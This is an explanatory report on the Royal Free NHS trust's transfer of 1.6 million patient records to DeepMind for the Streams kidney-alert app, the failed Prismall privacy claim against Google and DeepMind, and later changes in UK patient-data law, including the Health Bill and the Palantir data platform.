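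DeepMind had earlier promised more than this. IT Pro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* (2018) quotes its assurance that it operated autonomously from Google. The company had also said that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". There is no evidence that Google connected any Streams record to a user's account. But once Google ran Streams, the app was a Google product, so the assurance about products and services no longer held in its ordinary sense. Patients' remaining protection was the hospitals' control of the data under their contracts and the law.

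Research Professional News reported that the move also ended the independent panel. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that members had questioned their access to information, the power of their recommendations and whether DeepMind could stay independent. The panel had done useful work, but it depended on the company it was reviewing, and it ended just as the risk it had warned about became real.

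The hospitals had more power than the reviewers because Google needed new contracts with them. Digital Health's *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (2019) lists five trusts that moved their agreements for Streams or research projects to Google: the Royal Free, Imperial College Healthcare, Taunton and Somerset, Moorfields and University College London Hospitals. Yeovil District Hospital declined and told the BBC it did not need Streams at the time. DeepMind (2019) announced on 18 September that the transfer was complete.

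The ICO had warned the hospitals before the transfer that a contract with Google would not be enough. They also had to take and document other steps to reduce the risks, such as audits and reports.

### A prediction model and the end of Streams

DeepMind told a research ethics committee in 2015 that it could build something better than the national AKI algorithm. By July 2019 it had a machine-learning model that could give clinicians up to 48 hours' warning of AKI. According to Digital Health, the model predicted AKI in 90% of the patients who went on to need dialysis. DeepMind trained it on de-identified patient records from the United States Department of Veterans Affairs.

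The model addressed a weakness that the UCL-led researchers had suggested might explain their results. Creatinine can rise hours or even days after the kidneys are injured, so even a fast alert may come too late. The model also showed that DeepMind could pursue its machine-learning plans without the Royal Free's identifiable records. King and others hoped to add it to Streams eventually.

In the same month, the Royal Free said it would introduce the app at Barnet Hospital and look at using it for sepsis. In September it signed its new agreements with Google Health UK. It stopped using Streams to detect AKI around November 2019. The High Court's account gives no reason for the change.

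The trust kept using Streams for some time afterwards, presumably to look up records, which was its other function. The trust's original reason for sending so many people's records was that any of them might return with AKI. That reason no longer applied without the alerts, and the second large deletion took place in the same month that the alerts stopped.

Other hospitals also stopped using Streams. Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust's *Trust updates technology partnership to continue improvements to patient care* reports that Google Health told the trust it planned to shut the app down, and that staff there stopped using it at the end of July 2021. The Royal Free had stopped using it altogether by 31 January 2023.

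Hughes estimated from the app's data that it had produced about 52,000 AKI alerts. If each alert had been for a different person, that would be equivalent to about 3% of the 1.6 million people whose records the trust had sent. The true share was lower, because the app could send several alerts about one patient and some alerts were for people who first came to the hospital after 2015.

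## 2021 to 2024: The patients' claim for damages

While the Royal Free was phasing out Streams, Andrew Prismall, who had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free Hospital, sought compensation for everyone whose records it had sent to DeepMind. On 28 September 2021 he began a claim for breach of data protection law on behalf of about 1.6 million people. He dropped it four months later, and in April 2022 he brought a second claim, this time against Google UK and DeepMind for misuse of private information. The High Court dismissed that claim in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in December 2024. Neither court held a trial or decided whether the companies had wronged any particular patient.

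### Suing on behalf of other people

English law has no general class action. Sharp and colleagues noted that only the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which hears competition and related consumer claims, has a procedure designed for one. In other courts, people suing over the same event can join one case as named claimants or ask for a group litigation order, under which a court manages their claims together. Either way, each person has to sign up. The High Court explained that this approach is uneconomic when each claim is worth only a few hundred pounds, and that usually only a small proportion of those eligible take part.

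The remaining route is the representative action, which is several hundred years old. One person sues on behalf of everyone who has "the same interest" in the claim. The others do not have to sign up or know about the case, but the result normally binds them. This was the only procedure that could cover 1.6 million people, most of whom Prismall's lawyers could not identify.

The "same interest" rule is meant to ensure that the representative can be trusted to argue for everyone. It rules out cases where an argument that helps some members would harm others. Damages are also difficult to claim this way, because they are meant to put each person in the position they would have been in without the wrong, so a court usually has to look at each person's loss. A representative can claim damages only if the court can calculate them in the same way for everyone, for example where a company wrongly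 charged all its customers the same fee.

### Lloyd v Google

The Supreme Court applied these rules to personal data in *Lloyd v Google* on 10 November 2021, six weeks after Prismall began his first claim. Richard Lloyd, a former director of the consumer magazine *Which?*, had sued Google on behalf of more than four million iPhone users, alleging that it had tracked their browsing without consent and sold the data. According to Reuters' *UK Supreme Court blocks $4.3 billion Google class action over iPhone tracking* (2021), the claim was worth £3.2 billion, or at most about £800 a person. To avoid examining each user's case, Lloyd sought the same sum for everyone as compensation for losing control of their data.

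The judges unanimously rejected the claim, for two reasons. First, the Data Protection Act 1998 gave compensation only for financial loss, physical or psychological injury, and distress. Loss of control over data was not enough, so each user would have to prove actual damage. Second, even if loss of control had counted, a court would still need to know what Google had done with each person's data. Lloyd's group included people who had visited one website once and seen no targeted advertising as a result. The court regarded any harm to them as trivial.

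Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, suggested another way to bring such a case. A representative could first ask the court to declare that the company had broken the law, and individuals could then use that ruling to claim their own damages. Lloyd had not proposed this, and Prismall's lawyers did not either, because it would have been uneconomic. A declaration produces no money, and the lawyers would still have to find and enrol individual claimants.

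Prismall's first claim relied on the same Act as Lloyd's, and he discontinued it on 31 January 2022.

### The second claim

Misuse of private information is a tort, a civil wrong for which people can sue. Judges developed it from the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It suited Prismall better than data protection law because courts award damages under it for loss of control over private information, as they did in *Gulati v MGN* (2015), a case about phone hacking by newspapers. The tort also applies to anyone who misuses private information, so it did not matter that the Information Commissioner had treated DeepMind as only a data processor.

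However, Lord Leggatt had already suggested that Lloyd might have avoided this route because a court would need evidence about each person to decide whether their information was private.

A court decides such a claim in two stages:

1. It asks whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information. The test is objective and takes account of all the circumstances, such as the purpose of the intrusion, the lack of consent, the effect on the claimant and whether the information was already public. The matter also has to be serious enough, so trivial information does not qualify.
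2. If the claimant passes the first stage, the court weighs that expectation against the defendant's competing interests, such as a newspaper's freedom to publish.

Prismall's claim failed mainly at the first stage. He argued that Google and DeepMind had misused the records by obtaining them under a contract that allowed uses beyond patient care, storing them before Streams was in use, using them to develop the app, and using them to build the companies' general capabilities. He did not complain about their use to treat patients from February 2017, which he accepted was direct care.

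In the High Court, Mrs Justice Heather Williams did not accept the fourth complaint as a separate wrong, because Prismall had identified no further use of the data to support it. But she agreed with him that the companies' wider plans mattered. Google and DeepMind had argued that those plans were irrelevant because they came to nothing, and she said a court should judge the transfer by what the companies intended when it took place.

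At the hearing, Prismall's barrister, Timothy Pitt-Payne, conceded that a representative action could not recover damages based on each patient's circumstances. He also conceded that if some members of the group had no viable claim, the group did not all have "the same interest" and the action could not go ahead. He therefore had to argue that the facts true of every patient were enough to give each of them a realistic claim. Lawyers call an imaginary patient with only those facts the "lowest common denominator" claimant.

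### The patient with the weakest claim

The judge used the evidence of DeepMind's Cían Hughes to work out what this patient would look like. Hughes said it was not at all unusual for someone to have visited the hospitals only once in the period. People often registered at the emergency department and left without seeing a clinician. The resulting message might contain only some of their personal details and a comment such as "unwell", or no reason for the visit.

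At paragraph 166 of her judgment, Williams set out eleven features of the minimum case:

1. The patient went to a Royal Free hospital once, and the message recorded the date and place.
2. The visit did not concern a sensitive or stigmatised condition.
3. The message gave the patient's name and part of their address, with a very general description of the medical problem or none.
4. The visit produced no other record.
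5. Information about the visit was already public, for example because the patient had posted it on social media.
6. DeepMind received the record and stored it securely for up to 12 months, in circumstances that arguably went beyond direct care. Nobody looked at it in that time.
7. The companies then planned to use the data both for Streams and for a wider, profitable collaboration, but never used it for the latter.
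8. Software converted the record automatically so that Streams could display it, but nobody opened it before the app went live.
9. The patient did not know about any of this and had not consented.
10. The use of the record in Streams from February 2017 was direct care.
11. The patient was not upset or worried. The only harm was the loss of control itself.

The lack of consent, the commercial plans and the early storage counted in this patient's favour. But Williams decided that, because the patient's record was so limited, so secure and already public, the patient had no realistic prospect of showing a reasonable expectation of privacy, or that the matter was serious enough.

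Two invented patients show why this defeated the claim for everyone. A man goes to the emergency department at Barnet Hospital in 2014 with a sore ankle. He posts about it online, gives the receptionist his name and part of his address, gets tired of waiting and goes home. A woman has attended the kidney clinic at the Royal Free Hospital for years. Her record holds hundreds of test results and notes about her mental health. She has told nobody about her illness.

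The woman seems to have a strong claim. But if Prismall relies on her medical history, she and the man do not have the same interest, because he does not share that history. If Prismall leaves it out, the claim rests only on the man's facts and fails. The woman therefore loses as part of the group, although no court has considered what happened to her.

The Linklaters audit had found an average of more than 100 messages per patient, but the judge could not take this into account because not every patient had that many. In practice, the number of people affected made the claim harder, since a larger group is more likely to include somebody whose record contains almost nothing.

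Williams also considered what damages this patient could have received if the claim had succeeded. DeepMind would have needed the records at some point for the app to work, so she would have allowed compensation only for the months it held them too early. She thought this would be no more than a nominal sum. Google's barrister, Antony White, pointed out that Prismall's side had never suggested even a rough figure.

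### Whether everything in a medical record is private

Prismall could have avoided this result if the man with the sore ankle also had a right to privacy in his record. Pitt-Payne therefore argued that any information created in the relationship between a patient and a doctor is private, whatever it contains, unless it is used for direct care. He accepted that news about someone's health might be trivial or already public, but said medical records were different because patients need to trust their doctors. He relied on *Z v Finland*, in which the European Court of Human Rights warned that people may avoid treatment if they fear disclosure, and on the Caldicott principles and professional guidance for doctors.

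The High Court rejected this argument. Williams agreed that the medical source of the information was highly relevant, but not that it was decisive. Courts have to consider all the circumstances, and the threshold of seriousness applies to every kind of information. Otherwise a hospital would infringe human rights whenever it mistakenly sent a harmless letter to the wrong address. She also did not see why information that a patient had already made public should become private again because a hospital recorded it.

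Earlier cases gave her some support. In *Campbell v MGN*, Baroness Hale had doubted that a public figure's cold or broken leg was private enough to justify restricting the press. In a 2019 case that also involved the Royal Free, a judge had doubted whether merely attending an emergency department was private information. Pitt-Payne replied that the first example did not come from a medical record and that the judge in the second had not needed to decide the point. The cases show that some medical information is trivial, but neither involved a hospital passing records to a company in bulk, so they give little guidance on a transfer of this kind.

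On appeal, Sharp and colleagues agreed with Williams but put more emphasis on patients' rights. They said that patients will normally have a reasonable expectation of privacy in identifiable information in their medical notes, but that this is only a starting point because the outcome depends on the facts of the case. They added that a patient who publishes something about their treatment does not necessarily lose privacy in the rest of their notes.

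The companies had supported their case with two newspaper articles. In one, a new mother described how Streams had helped with her treatment. In the other, Prismall talked about his liver transplant to encourage football fans to become organ donors. The appeal judges said Google's reliance on these patients' generosity was "not an attractive one", since Google had taken patients' data for its own commercial purposes without their knowledge. But this remark went further than the evidence, since Prismall had not shown that the data was used for anything beyond Streams.

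The appeal still failed because some patients might have made their treatment public themselves. Pitt-Payne offered to narrow the group to hospital patients whose messages showed that they had received treatment. The judges imagined a patient who went to Chase Farm with a suspected broken leg, was diagnosed with bruising, was given a painkiller and posted all of this online. This patient would fit the narrower definition but have no claim. Excluding such patients would have required knowing what each patient had made public, and nobody had that information.

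This reasoning correctly describes the tort, which protects information that is still private, but it answers the patients' complaint less well. Someone who tells their friends about a bruised leg has not agreed that a hospital may give their record to a technology company. That objection concerns the hospital's duty of confidence, however, and Prismall was not suing the hospital.

### How the courts treated direct care

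The companies also argued that everything they had done with the records was direct care, so patients had given implied consent. Williams accepted part of this. She decided that the tests on the kidney team's patients, whose number Hughes had put at 200 to 300, were clearly direct care. Those patients were being treated at the time, and their clinicians were looking at the same information in the hospital's usual systems.

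This conflicted with Caldicott's view that testing could not be direct care. Williams thought Caldicott had applied a blanket rule without considering the tests that Hughes described. Their disagreement was limited, however, because Caldicott was mainly concerned with the transfer of 1.6 million people's records, and Williams did not accept that all of that transfer was direct care. She found it arguable that sending the records about 16 months before the app went live, with wider purposes in mind, went beyond direct care.

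Another part of her reasoning could matter more to hospitals. She said that if the trust had sent the records when the app needed them, transferring and converting the data would have been direct care. On this view, a hospital could rely on implied consent to give a supplier the records of all its patients, including many who would never return, as long as it waited until shortly before the launch. But her view is a weak basis for a general rule, because Prismall had already conceded that the live use of the app was direct care, and both sides told her there was little case law on the question.

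Sharp and her colleagues did not say whether she was right. They reasoned that some of the companies' use of the data might count as direct care, but that Prismall did not represent patients whose data had been used in that way. This let them decide the appeal without defining the limits of direct care. No appeal court has yet resolved the dispute between the trust's lawyers and Caldicott over testing.

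### What the courts left open

The Court of Appeal stressed that it was not deciding whether individual patients had valid claims. Both sides accepted that such claims might succeed, subject to the time limits for suing. The court also recorded that the trust had not used section 251 support to share the records. It did not decide whether the trust should have done so, and it did not have to decide whether the trust had breached its duty of confidence.

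By the time of the appeal judgment, time limits probably left patients little prospect of suing individually. A claimant usually has six years to sue for a tort, and sometimes longer if the defendant concealed the facts. Prismall began his first claim one day before the sixth anniversary of the trust's agreement with Google, and his second one day before the sixth anniversary of the New Scientist article that revealed the deal. The appeal judgment came more than eight years after that article.

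Some of the patients might still have been able to continue the claim. The minimum case was based on people who had visited a hospital, and both sides seemed to accept that the judge's reasons did not apply to people in the radiology system or those whose GPs had sent blood samples to the trust. The appeal judges asked Pitt-Payne whether he wanted to continue with these patients alone, but he did not ask to. White suggested that this smaller group would not make the claim worth funding, but the judges said they could not tell whether that was the reason.

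### Criticism and defence of the ruling

Dove and Taylor (2025) discussed the appeal in the *Medical Law Review*. According to Maynooth University, where Dove teaches, they consider the judgment significant for deciding when patients can expect privacy in their medical records, how serious a misuse has to be, and when a patient's own publicity undermines a claim.

Mourby is more critical. She argues that English courts have turned a reasonable expectation of privacy from one useful indicator into a test that every claimant must pass. The European Court of Human Rights treats it as important but not conclusive. Because the *Prismall* claim failed at the first stage, Google and DeepMind never had to justify a transfer of this size as necessary and proportionate.

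Mourby's proposed presumption of privacy would require a defendant either to produce evidence that a patient's information was not private or to justify using it. This would help individual patients, who would no longer have to persuade a judge that their expectations of privacy were reasonable. Prismall's action would probably have failed anyway, because defendants could still show that some patients had made their information public, and one such patient was enough to defeat the whole group. Mourby also acknowledges that the Supreme Court declined to adopt such a legal presumption in a 2022 case about criminal investigations.

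There is also a good case for the ruling. An equal payment to everyone would have given the man with the sore ankle money for almost no harm, and the woman with kidney disease far less than she might deserve. Prismall's lawyers said that anyone who wanted more could leave the group, but most members did not know they were in it. The judges also applied a test that Prismall's side had accepted, and his lawyers had chosen to bring the claim in this form.

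A right to sue individually was of little use to most patients, because few people would pay for a lawyer to recover a few hundred pounds. The Information Commissioner had already decided not to fine the trust, and neither the trust nor the companies paid any penalty or damages for a transfer that the regulator had found unlawful.

### Collective claims since the ruling

The case does not appear to have gone further. The UK Supreme Court's *Permission to Appeal* (2025) covers decisions from June to December 2025 and does not mention *Prismall*. Neither do the court's lists for February to May, which include other cases the Court of Appeal decided in December 2024. The lists do not rule out an application that the parties withdrew, but the Court of Appeal's decision stands.

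Lawyers expected the claim's failure to discourage similar cases. After the High Court ruled in 2023, *Case Law, Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (Kamil, 2023) predicted material consequences for representative actions over private information. After the appeal, 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* concluded that such actions were probably no longer viable in information law. The Court of Appeal itself said only that they would always be "very difficult to bring".

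Representative actions remain possible in other fields. In 2023 the High Court allowed one to proceed for clients of a patent and trademark firm who said it had received secret commissions on their renewals. The court could use the same method to calculate what each client was owed, without asking how the commissions had affected each of them. There is no similar way to calculate the harm from the loss of a medical record.

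Collective claims in which each person is a named claimant have become easier. In 2019 Paymaster, a company that ran the Sussex Police pension scheme, posted officers' benefit statements to out-of-date addresses. The statements included dates of birth, national insurance numbers and salary details. More than 400 current and former officers sued, but only 14 could show an arguable case that someone had opened and read their statement. The High Court struck out the other claims.

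The Court of Appeal reversed this on 22 August 2025 in *Farley v Paymaster*. Warby (2025), giving the main judgment, held that the officers could show a breach of data protection law without proving that anyone had read the statements, and that there was no minimum level of seriousness for compensation. Osborne Clarke's *Equiniti and beyond* (2025) described the decision as a blow to organisations that want courts to dismiss claims worth only a few hundred pounds, and noted that fear of misuse can be enough for compensation.

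*Farley* would not have saved Prismall's claim. *Court of Appeal confirms no de minimis principle applies* (Curtain and Foster, 2025) points out that the threshold still exists for misuse of private information. The officers in *Farley* also sued under the data protection law that took effect in 2018, whereas the Royal Free sent its records to DeepMind under the 1998 Act. And each officer had to join the case and describe their own fear or distress, which a representative action is meant to avoid. The ruling helps people who know about a breach and are willing to join a claim, but most of the Royal Free's patients neither knew about the breach nor signed up.

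Even this improvement is uncertain. Paymaster appealed, and the UK Supreme Court is considering whether a threshold of seriousness applies to damages under current data protection law, according to its case summary for *Michael Farley and 431 others v Paymaster (1836) Limited*. The court heard the appeal on 7 and 8 October 2026 and has not yet given judgment.

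## 2018 to 2026: Changes in the law on patient data

On 25 May 2018 the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, and the Data Protection Act 2018 replaced the 1998 Act, which the Royal Free had broken. The United Kingdom kept the regulation after leaving the EU, as the UK GDPR. The dispute over implied consent concerns the duty of confidence, which is still common law. The new statute therefore deals much better with the trust's late paperwork and loose contract than with the question Caldicott raised.

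### Assessments, contracts and fines

The trust began its privacy impact assessment after signing the agreement, and in 2015 no statute required one. Article 35 of the GDPR now requires a controller to complete a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing likely to create a high risk for people. Large-scale use of health data is one of the article's examples. The controller must describe the project, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and explain how it will reduce the risks. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the ICO before going ahead.

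A transfer like the one in 2015 would clearly need a data protection impact assessment. But the hospital writes the assessment itself, and usually does not have to publish it or send it to anyone. A trust that sincerely believed it needed everyone's records could say so there and go ahead with the transfer.

The rule on data minimisation has changed less. The 1998 Act required data to be "not excessive". Data must now be "limited to what is necessary", and a controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies. Denham had already reasoned this way in 2017. The law now supports her approach, but it still gives no guidance on how many records are needed to test hospital software.

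DeepMind avoided any finding against it because the 1998 Act placed no duties on processors. Since 2018 a processor has had to secure the data, keep records of what it does with them and act only on the controller's documented instructions. It must also warn the controller if it thinks an instruction is unlawful. In 2018 Linklaters still had to recommend adding this duty to the Streams contract. A processor that decides what the data are used for becomes a controller in law.

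These duties would not have shifted much of the blame in the Royal Free case. The controller is still responsible for the legal basis, the number of records and telling patients. If the ICO again accepted that DeepMind was only a processor, most of its findings would again be against the hospital.

The maximum fine for breaching the basic principles, such as fairness and data minimisation, rose from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For failures over impact assessments or processors' duties, the limit is £8.7 million or 2%. The ICO also no longer has to show that a breach was likely to cause substantial damage or distress. That requirement was the best legal explanation for why there was no fine in 2017.

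### Telling patients and letting them object

Under the GDPR, a controller must tell people why it uses their data and who will receive it. However, it may name categories of recipient instead of the recipients themselves, so a hospital could try to comply with a line about "IT suppliers" on its website, similar to the Royal Free's notice in 2016.

Caldicott closed part of this gap in December 2020 by adding an eighth principle to the seven that NHS bodies already followed: "Inform patients and service users about how their confidential information is used." Her aim was again "no surprises" for patients. Under the principle, a hospital should at least provide relevant and accessible information, and in some cases do more. The Bristol scheme that posted a letter to every resident would easily meet this standard. The principle is guidance, so ignoring it is not an offence.

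Patients can also object more easily, because they no longer have to show substantial damage or distress. When a public body relies on its public duties as its legal basis for using their data, a patient can object on grounds related to their own situation, and the body must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

The national data opt-out, which Caldicott recommended in a 2016 review, began on the same day as the GDPR. It lets a person in England tell the NHS once that it may not use their confidential information for research and planning. Hospitals must then leave that person out when they share identifiable records for those purposes without consent. By July 2026, 5.69% of patients had opted out (House of Lords Library, 2026).

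The opt-out has never covered direct care, so its protection depends on how a hospital classifies a project. It would not have helped the Royal Free's patients as long as the trust classed Streams as direct care. If the trust had applied for section 251 support, it would normally have had to remove everyone who had opted out, which at the 2026 rate would be about 91,000 of 1.6 million people. The opt-out also does not apply to data that no longer identify anyone.

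### The National Data Guardian's powers

The Health and Social Care (National Data Guardian) Act 2018 made Caldicott's post as National Data Guardian (NDG) statutory from April 2019. The NDG can now publish formal guidance on health and adult social care data in England, and public bodies and their contracted care providers must have regard to it. A hospital can depart from the guidance, but it needs a reason it could defend in court.

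The NDG still cannot stop a transfer, demand the return of records or impose a fine. The Act would have given Caldicott's opinion more weight with the Royal Free, but the trust would not have had to act on it. A company that only supplies software probably has no duty to consider the guidance, because it does not provide care.

### Research and the 2025 Act

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the data protection rules again, and most of those changes took effect in early 2026. It defines scientific research as any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether publicly or privately funded, commercial or non-commercial. Technological development and demonstration can qualify. People can also consent to a broad area of research when its exact purposes are not yet known.

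A controller that collected data from people itself, as a hospital does, may now reuse the data for research without informing each person if doing so would take disproportionate effort. It must protect people in other ways, such as by publishing the information. In a project like Streams, a trust with 1.6 million patients could argue that writing to all of them would be disproportionate, although the Bristol letters suggest that such a mailing is possible. If the trust could also describe its tests as research, data protection law would require less notice than it did in 2018. The duty of confidence would still apply, because the Act does not remove it.

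Peers debating the bill worried about how far it would loosen the rules. In the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, the Conservative peer Lord Kamall supported an amendment to keep personal health data out of a new legal basis for using data without consent. Another speaker argued that technology companies have no duty to pursue social goods and that Parliament was the only barrier left.

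The Act also lets the government impose information standards on the companies that supply IT to the NHS. Earlier law applied mainly to the health bodies that bought the IT. The change should make it easier for hospitals to move records between systems, which addresses the DeepMind reviewers' concern about lock-in better than their concern about privacy.

Researchers increasingly analyse patient records inside secure data environments, controlled computing spaces that the records are not meant to leave. According to the House of Lords Library, approved researchers see only the data relevant to their project, with identifying details removed. NHS England runs a national environment, and there are ten regional ones. The government's new Health Data Research Service is due to open its first parts by the end of 2026 as a single route to this data. It has £500 million of public money and £100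 million from the charity Wellcome.

If the Royal Free had followed this model, DeepMind would not have had its own copy of the patient data. But the controls depend on how well the host applies them. In April 2026, data from UK Biobank, a study of 500,000 volunteers, appeared for sale online after approved researchers had downloaded them.

### The Health Bill and the single patient record

The largest change is still before Parliament. The government's Health Bill would create a single patient record for England, so that clinicians could see a person's GP, hospital and social care information together and patients could see it in the NHS App. In its fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), the government promises that by March 2027 clinicians will have better access to the records of at least 80% of patients through existing regional systems. All patients are to see a core set of their data from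 2028, starting with extra detail for maternity and frailty care, and the full range by 2030.

The bill leaves most of the details to regulations made by the health secretary, which would set out who must share data, who may see them and how the rules would be enforced. The law firm Hill Dickinson notes in *The Single Patient Record* (2026) that these regulations could impose fines and set aside the duty of confidence, and would need approval from both Houses of Parliament.

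A statute that required hospitals to share records for care and lifted the duty of confidence would remove the central legal problem in the Royal Free case. Nobody would have to ask whether patients had given implied consent or would have expected the sharing. Parliament's approval and the limits in the regulations would protect patients instead. That is more honest than inferring consent from people who knew nothing about a project, but it would also take away the argument that Caldicott used against the trust.

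**Who would control GP records.** Each GP practice is now the data controller for its own patients' records. The partners decide what to share and answer for it in law, as the London GP trainee Ali (2026), in *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, explains. On 10 June 2026 a health minister, Baroness Merron, said that the government had not decided who would control the data in the new record. Her answer, which Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records* (2026) reproduces, gave only a "starting position":

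- Practices and hospitals would remain controllers of the data they hold and of what they share.
- Regulations would oblige them to share relevant data with the record.
- The record's operator would also become a controller wherever it decides, under the regulations, why and how to process the data.

A practice could therefore remain a controller in name but lose its most important choice, whether to share data at all. Merron said the government would publish the legal framework before any data entered the record but gave no date. If the framework clearly divides duties between practices and the operator, patients will know whom to hold responsible, which they could not learn from the 2015 agreement.

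**Opt-outs.** The government's fact sheet mentions no right to opt out of the single record. Patients can already opt out of the Summary Care Record, a shorter national record of details such as medicines and allergies. An amendment in medConfidential's *Health Bill* (2026) would write the national data opt-out into statute, with exemptions mainly for direct care. In *Second Reading of the Health Bill*, the campaign group also demanded a statutory opt-out from the single record, because it expects officials to weaken anything less. The government is reviewing the existing national opt-out.

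Ministers defend the record mainly on grounds of patient safety. The fact sheet cites a 2025 review of the deaths of 611 women during pregnancy or in the year after. It reports that fragmented care and poor communication, which often left critical information unshared, were a significant factor in nearly half of the deaths. The fact sheet also cites a public consultation with 2,000 people, most of whom supported the record. HTN's *Health Bill in House of Commons draws questions on data privacy* (2026) reported that James Murray, the health secretary, told MPs the system would link data without moving them and would log who looked at them. If the final design works that way, no supplier would need to hold a complete copy of the data, as DeepMind did for the Royal Free.

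Ministers add that the bill creates no new legal route for research or planning, so anyone who wants the data for those purposes must already have a legal basis. This is accurate but less reassuring than it sounds, because ministers may widen the existing routes. Understanding Patient Data's *Single Patient Record Second Reading Briefing* (2026), from an organisation that studies public attitudes to health data, mentions possible reform of the 2002 regulations that permit some uses without consent. If ministers loosened those regulations, the same clause would open a far larger store of linked records.

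GPs mostly accept the clinical case. Ali calls joined-up records invaluable for care and recalls emergency departments scrambling at midnight to piece together a patient's history. She objects that control would pass from clinicians to politicians. This fear is more concrete because the same bill would abolish NHS England, and the health department is due to take over its work. Lloyd (2026) reports in *The single patient record*, an article for the law firm Bevan Brittan, that the British Medical Association's GP committee raised the question of controllership as soon as the government proposed the record. A critic in Pulse, a magazine for GPs, wanted patients and doctors to know who was asking for data, why and when.

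medConfidential told Pulse that the record would open GP data without limit to staff across the NHS. The fact sheet promises access according to a person's role, with sanctions for misuse, so the charge will be fair or unfair depending on regulations that ministers have yet to make. The campaigners' point about insiders is stronger. Ministers have said that the system will count as critical national infrastructure, but that status does nothing to stop an authorised user from looking up a neighbour.

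In the Commons committee, an MP proposed a health data charter and warned that reasonable worries about privacy could derail a single patient record that everyone thought necessary. On 1 December, PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026) still called for stronger patient rights in the bill. According to the House of Lords Library, public concern had already led the NHS to suspend two earlier schemes to collect GP data centrally, care.data and General Practice Data for Planning and Research.

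At the start of December 2026 the Health Bill was still in the House of Lords and was not law. MPs gave it a second reading on 1 June and examined it in committee from 16 June to 16 July, according to UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026). The Commons finished its report stage on 8 September, and the bill went to the Lords the next day. Peers began examining it in committee in the autumn and held their fifth day of committee on 17 November. UK Parliament published a seventh list of amendments for the committee on 24 November. After committee, peers have a report stage and a third reading, and the Commons must then agree to any changes.

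The EU's regulation on the European Health Data Space gives people a legal right to opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, although member states may override it for some important public purposes. The regulation came into force in March 2025, and most of its rules on secondary use apply from March 2029. Companies and researchers will apply to a national body for a permit and will work on anonymised or pseudonymised data in a secure environment. The permitted purposes include training and testing algorithms, and the regulation bans uses such as advertising. Member states may also let people opt out of the sharing of their electronic records for care across the new system. The regulation does not apply in England, where the opt-out from secondary use still rests on policy.

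### Enforcement since 2018

Although the new law allows higher fines, the ICO appears to have fined only one NHS trust under it between May 2018 and the end of 2025. In 2022 the Tavistock and Portman trust in London paid £78,400 after staff sent emails to about 1,800 patients of its gender identity clinic that showed recipients one another's email addresses. The ICO had reduced the fine to about a tenth of the amount it first calculated.

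The reduction followed a June 2022 announcement by John Edwards, Denham's successor, that the ICO would fine public bodies only in the most serious cases. He argued that a fine on a hospital comes out of the budget for patients' services, so it may also harm the victims of the breach. The Society for Computers and Law had doubted in 2017 that this reasoning explained the ICO's leniency, but five years later it was the basis of official policy. The ICO has usually issued reprimands, which are published criticisms, instead of fines. NHS Highland received one in 2023 after a message revealed the email addresses of 37 people who were probably using HIV services.

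Edwards's argument about hospital budgets is reasonable, but it makes a fine near the £17.5 million limit unlikely for an NHS trust. Suppliers face a greater risk. In March 2025 the ICO issued its first fine to a processor, £3.07 million for Advanced Computer Software Group, an NHS supplier whose weak security had let criminals take the data of more than 79,000 people.

Both fines were for failing to keep data from outsiders. Neither involved a hospital deliberately giving a company too many records that were then kept safe. The ICO has stronger powers over that kind of breach than it had in 2017, but it has not yet fined an NHS body for one.

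### Consent for testing software

In August 2019 Caldicott wrote that organisations introducing new technology were eager to do the right thing but struggled to work out what that was. Later NHS guidance on artificial intelligence keeps her distinction between using a tool and developing one. A clinician who uses a finished tool on a patient can rely on implied consent. A team that builds or trains a tool is generally doing research or another secondary activity, so it needs explicit consent, section 251 support or data that do not identify anyone.

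The difficult stage lies between the two, when a nearly finished product runs on live records and clinicians compare its answers with their own but do not act on them. Under NHS safety standards, a hospital should still assess a system's risks before using it, as in 2015. Caldicott and Mrs Justice Williams disagreed about whether such tests are direct care, and the Court of Appeal left the point open.

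The disagreement matters less for a small test, because a hospital can ask 300 patients for permission or limit the test to people whose own clinicians are present. Either step would satisfy Williams and remove much of Caldicott's concern about scale. For a test that needs the records of people who are not in hospital, section 251 support is the safest route, but the hospital must apply and wait for approval. Neither the 2018 Act nor the 2025 Act specifies whether implied consent can ever cover such a test. The Health Bill's regulations would cover sharing through the single patient record, not a trust sharing its own records with a developer.

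## 2020 to 2026: The national data platform and Palantir

Streams involved one hospital trust and a private agreement. Since 2024 NHS England has worked on a national scale with Palantir, an American data-analysis company that also works for the Ministry of Defence, after an open tender and under the stricter data protection law of 2018. Palantir leads the group of firms that supplies the Federated Data Platform, software that brings together information from separate NHS computer systems, such as waiting lists, operating theatre schedules and bed numbers. The platform is the best available test of whether the health service has got better at holding a big supplier to account.

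### How Palantir won the contract

Palantir first worked for the government during the Covid-19 pandemic for a nominal £1, according to Onwurah (2026) in *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision*. Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, puts the company's contracts with British public bodies since 2023 at more than £500 million. Palantir's early health work was on the Covid-19 Datastore, which gathered data for the pandemic response. The campaign group Foxglove says it won its challenge to those deals, which Hegarty (2026) describes as secret in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*.

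In November 2023, after an open tender, NHS England chose a consortium of Palantir, Accenture, PwC, Carnall Farrar and NECS to supply the permanent platform. According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, several assessors scored the bids on criteria that included technical capability, data security and information governance. The contract is worth up to £330 million over seven years and can cover up to 240 NHS organisations, but NHS England committed to only the first three years, from March 2024 to March 2027.

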